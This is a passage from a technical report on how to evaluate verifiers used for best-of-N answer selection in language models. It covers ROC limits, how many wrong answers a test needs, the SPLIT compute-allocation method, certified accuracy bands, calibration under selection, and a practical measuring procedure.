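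Other one-number summaries have the same weakness as the area. Youden's index, which Mukherjee and colleagues use as one part of their formula, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 0.6 for both the lenient and the strict verifier, although the lenient verifier's limit is 63% and the strict verifier's is 100%.

Dorner and colleagues checked their formula on individual GSM8K questions, using 1,000 scored answers per question, and it predicted accuracy closely. They estimated the ROC curves from the same answers, so this confirms the formula but doesn't show that one can predict accuracy at large N from a small sample. On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to three candidates and then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters also did equally well at first and then diverged.

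They also prove that extrapolation is not guaranteed to work in general. If a verifier's accuracy levels off below 100%, other verifiers can match that accuracy almost exactly up to any chosen N, then approach 0% or 100% as N grows further. Real verifiers may rarely behave this way, but only a test at the intended N can rule it out.

An ROC curve that pools answers from many problems can also make a verifier look better at best-of-N selection than it is, because the verifier may give higher scores to answers to easy problems, while best-of-N only compares answers to the same problem. Iyengar found this with a verifier for software patches. The area under the curve was 0.79 for all patches pooled but 0.75 within individual tasks.

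### How many wrong answers does a test need?

The start of the ROC curve is the hardest part to measure because it depends on rare events. Suppose a verifier accepts none of 300 wrong answers in a test. A verifier with a 1% false positive rate would do this about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the test shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%.

That is weak assurance for a system that draws many candidates. If each of 100 candidates had a 1% chance of being a false accept, the pool would contain at least one false accept 63% of the time. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per candidate must be under about 0.05%. To demonstrate such a low rate, the verifier would have to reject all of about 5,800 wrong answers in a test.

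These figures assume that the wrong answers are independent. If 300 wrong answers come from ten problems, and the verifier tends to accept all or none of the wrong answers to each problem, the test is closer to ten observations than 300. Ten observations without a false accept show only that the rate is below 26%.

A more direct test is to run the selection itself. A developer could generate 100 candidates for each of 300 problems, have the verifier select one per problem, and grade only those 300. This takes 30,000 generated answers but few labels, and it measures best-of-100 accuracy to within about six percentage points. It also counts a false accept only when the verifier selects that answer.

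### Deciding how to spend the compute

A verifier may be good enough for one budget or set of problems but not for another. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small labeled pilot, typically 8 to 64 answers per problem, to choose how many candidates to draw, which generators to use and how much to verify. It estimates how problem difficulty and verifier errors vary, puts these estimates into the success formula from earlier in the report, and picks the best option within the budget.

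Iyengar tested SPLIT on public data from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and software repair. SPLIT chose a setting using half of the problems, and Iyengar measured that setting's accuracy on the other half. In each test, at least one version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best setting in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points below the best setting in one or more tests.

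The value of checking each candidate several times depended on the problems. In one test, a call to a language-model judge used as much compute as generating an answer. The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell short of the best setting.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge call per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |

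On MATH-500, where many wrong answers are accepted by most of the judges, extra judge calls did not help, even ignoring the compute they used. On GPQA, making nine calls instead of one raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

The judges' error rates varied with question difficulty, so averaging them made the formula's prediction less accurate. When Iyengar used one average error rate for all GPQA questions, the formula predicted a gain of 10.0 points with 64 candidates, about twice the actual gain. With the rates measured on each pilot question, it predicted 4.6 points.

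A useful verifier can also do harm when there are too few candidates. On SWE-bench Verified, a single attempt by a coding agent solved 32.5% of tasks. Rejecting attempts that the verifier scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter threw out correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more. With at least two attempts, returning the top-scored attempt did better than any of the filters.

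Adding a second generator helps only if it does better on the problems the first one still fails. Models often fail on the same problems, so the gain can be small. For Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on MATH, the gain would have been about 5 points if their failures were independent, but it was only 1.6.

The best selection method also varies between benchmarks. Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers, picked correct answers 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it did so only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge call.

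SPLIT is better at choosing between settings than at predicting accuracy. When the system returned the top-scored software patch, SPLIT's forecasts beyond the pilot were off by an average of 3.3 points, while those of a simple power law were off by 1.6. SPLIT's forecasts depended heavily on the assumed shape of the upper tail of the scores, which is hard to estimate from a small pilot.

### Certifying an accuracy curve

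If someone measures accuracy at different numbers of candidates, N, and picks the N with the highest accuracy, that measurement will tend to be high partly by luck. An ordinary 95% confidence interval at each N doesn't account for this selection. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, instead calculate a band that has a 95% probability of containing the whole accuracy curve, from one candidate to a chosen maximum, so the guarantee still holds when N is chosen using the band.

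Their main example uses 100 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, up to 64 candidates and a band of about ±3.1 percentage points. A standard design with a fixed sample size needs 192,000 generated answers, which would cost $4.61. Their method needed 79,133, which cost $1.91.

Most of the saving comes from treating the benchmark as a fixed list of questions. With 64 candidates, about three quarters of the variation in whether the selected answer is correct comes from differences between questions. If every question is run equally often, that variation doesn't add to the error of the estimate. The only variation left to estimate is between repeated runs of the same question, which is done by running each question twice and counting how often exactly one of the two selected answers is correct.

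The method also saves labels. As candidates arrive one at a time, only those that beat the highest score so far need a label. The k-th candidate does this with probability 1/k, so a run of 64 candidates needs about five labels on average. The MMLU-Pro example used 6,160 labels, but many answers were repeats, so the grader had to check only 256 distinct ones.

The verifier scored each candidate by the average log-probability that the generator, gpt-6-luna, gave to its own tokens. On the certified curve, estimated accuracy rose only from 73.6% with one candidate to 76.7% with 64, while majority vote reached 78.7% and coverage 96.0%. Based on the bands, coverage was more than 12 points above best-of-64 accuracy, so a better verifier could improve the result considerably.

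Sarkar and Baichoo also examined 185 sets of stored scores that many verifiers had given to two Llama models' answers on four benchmarks. Half of the accuracy curves came within 3.1 points of their peak by ten candidates. In a larger collection of 217 sets, no curve was more than 3.1 points below its peak at 64 candidates. This agrees with the earlier finding that large declines are uncommon at moderate N.

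The certificate covers only the listed questions. To extend it to new questions of the same kind, Sarkar and Baichoo widen the band by

√(ln(2K/α) / 2m),

where K is the largest number of candidates, m is the number of questions and α is the extra risk of error. For 100 questions, 64 candidates and α = 0.05, this adds about 20 percentage points on each side. Reducing the addition to 3.1 points would take about 4,000 questions. Their method isn't always cheaper either. For a band twice as wide, it usually needed more answers than the cheapest alternative.

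### Does calibration survive selection?

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of step verifiers in *Know What You Don't Know*. They treated each score as the probability that the generator would go on to reach the right answer, and estimated the true probability from repeated continuations, as in Monte Carlo labeling.

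The verifiers often overestimated the chance of success, especially with weak generators and hard problems. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual success for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen step verifier before and after the team recalibrated it.

| Generator | Problems | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH-500 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH-500 | 27.9 | 9.4 |
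| Qwen 2.5 7B | AIME | 35.5 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | AIME | 50.8 | 6.9 |

The errors arise partly because the verifier's scores don't account for which generator will finish the solution. Park and colleagues therefore retrained the verifier's output layer for each generator, using 500 MATH training problems. The new layer predicts a range of plausible success rates instead of one number. Some of the improvement on AIME may come simply from lowering all the scores, since the generators rarely solve these problems.

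Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so recalibration is mainly useful for deciding how many candidates to draw. If each one is correct with probability p, the number needed for at least one correct candidate with probability C is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

For C = 0.99, the required number of candidates is 7 when p is 0.5 and 90 when p is 0.05. If the verifier's estimate of p is 0.5 but the true value is 0.05, sampling would stop at 7 candidates, with only a 30% chance that at least one is correct.

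Park and colleagues saw this happen with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500. Sampling a fixed 64 candidates per problem gave 64.4% accuracy. When the original verifier's scores set the number of candidates, it was about one per problem, and accuracy was 46.7%, the same as for a single sample. With the recalibrated verifier, accuracy was 62.2% using 36% as many candidates as the fixed design. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) predicted the range differently and improved calibration further, but only for verifiers that already ranked solutions reliably.

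Good calibration on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee good calibration on selected ones. Suppose half of the problems are easy. On these, 90% of candidates are correct and score 0.9, while the others are wrong and score 0. On the hard half, every candidate is wrong, but 10% still score 0.9 and the rest score 0. Across all candidates, exactly 90% of those that score 0.9 are correct, so the verifier is perfectly calibrated. Selection breaks this:

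| N | Average score of the winner | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.82 | 50% |
| 64 | 0.90 | 50% |

With 64 candidates, nearly every hard problem has a wrong answer that scores 0.9, so the selected answers' scores suggest 90% accuracy when the actual accuracy is 50%. If the verifier were calibrated on each problem separately, the selected answers' scores would still match their accuracy, because the other candidates' scores would add no information about whether the selected answer is correct.

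A verifier that sees all the candidates together can do better. In the example, about 58 of 64 candidates score 0.9 on an easy problem and about six do on a hard one, so the number of high scores shows which problems are hard. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small verifier that judges each answer using the generator's internal representations of all of them. For the answers selected from 64 candidates, its scores matched actual accuracy better than those of verifiers that judge each answer alone, including the Qwen step verifier.

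It also selected answers better on problems from the AMC 12, a high-school mathematics contest, reaching 58.7% accuracy with 64 candidates, compared with 55.2% for the Qwen step verifier. The advantage was consistent only with about 16 or more candidates, and Kim and colleagues tested only mathematics. The method also needs access to the generator's internals, so it cannot be used with models available only through an online service.

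### A measuring procedure

Developers can test a verifier for best-of-N as follows:

1. Collect problems with reference answers that resemble those the system will face. Leave out any used to train the verifier, and set some aside for a final check.
2. Generate several times as many candidates per problem as the largest N under consideration. Score them all and grade them against the reference answers. Have a person check some of the top-scored ones, since the grader and the verifier may make the same mistakes.
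3. Calculate accuracy and the winner's average verifier score for each N. If a problem has M candidates and no ties, the one ranked i-th from the bottom wins in C(i − 1, N − 1) of the C(M, N) possible pools of N, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these shares for the correct candidates gives the accuracy without any new sampling.
4. Plot both curves against N, along with coverage and majority vote. Do the same for easy and hard problems separately.
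5. Stop where the curves part, meaning that the score keeps rising but accuracy no longer does. If several values of N are too close to tell apart, use the smallest.
6. Confirm the choice on the problems set aside, and repeat the test when the generator, the verifier or the kind of problem changes.

In the calibration example, the verifier's score doubles between one candidate and 64, but accuracy rises only slightly, and almost all of that gain comes by the fourth candidate. If majority vote does as well as the verifier at every N, the verifier isn't worth using. If coverage is far above the accuracy of both methods, a better verifier would help more than a larger N.

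A verifier needs to be tested again when the generator changes, because a larger share of a stronger generator's wrong programs tends to pass the same unit tests. In Iyengar's analysis of HumanEval, the original unit tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna 7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o.
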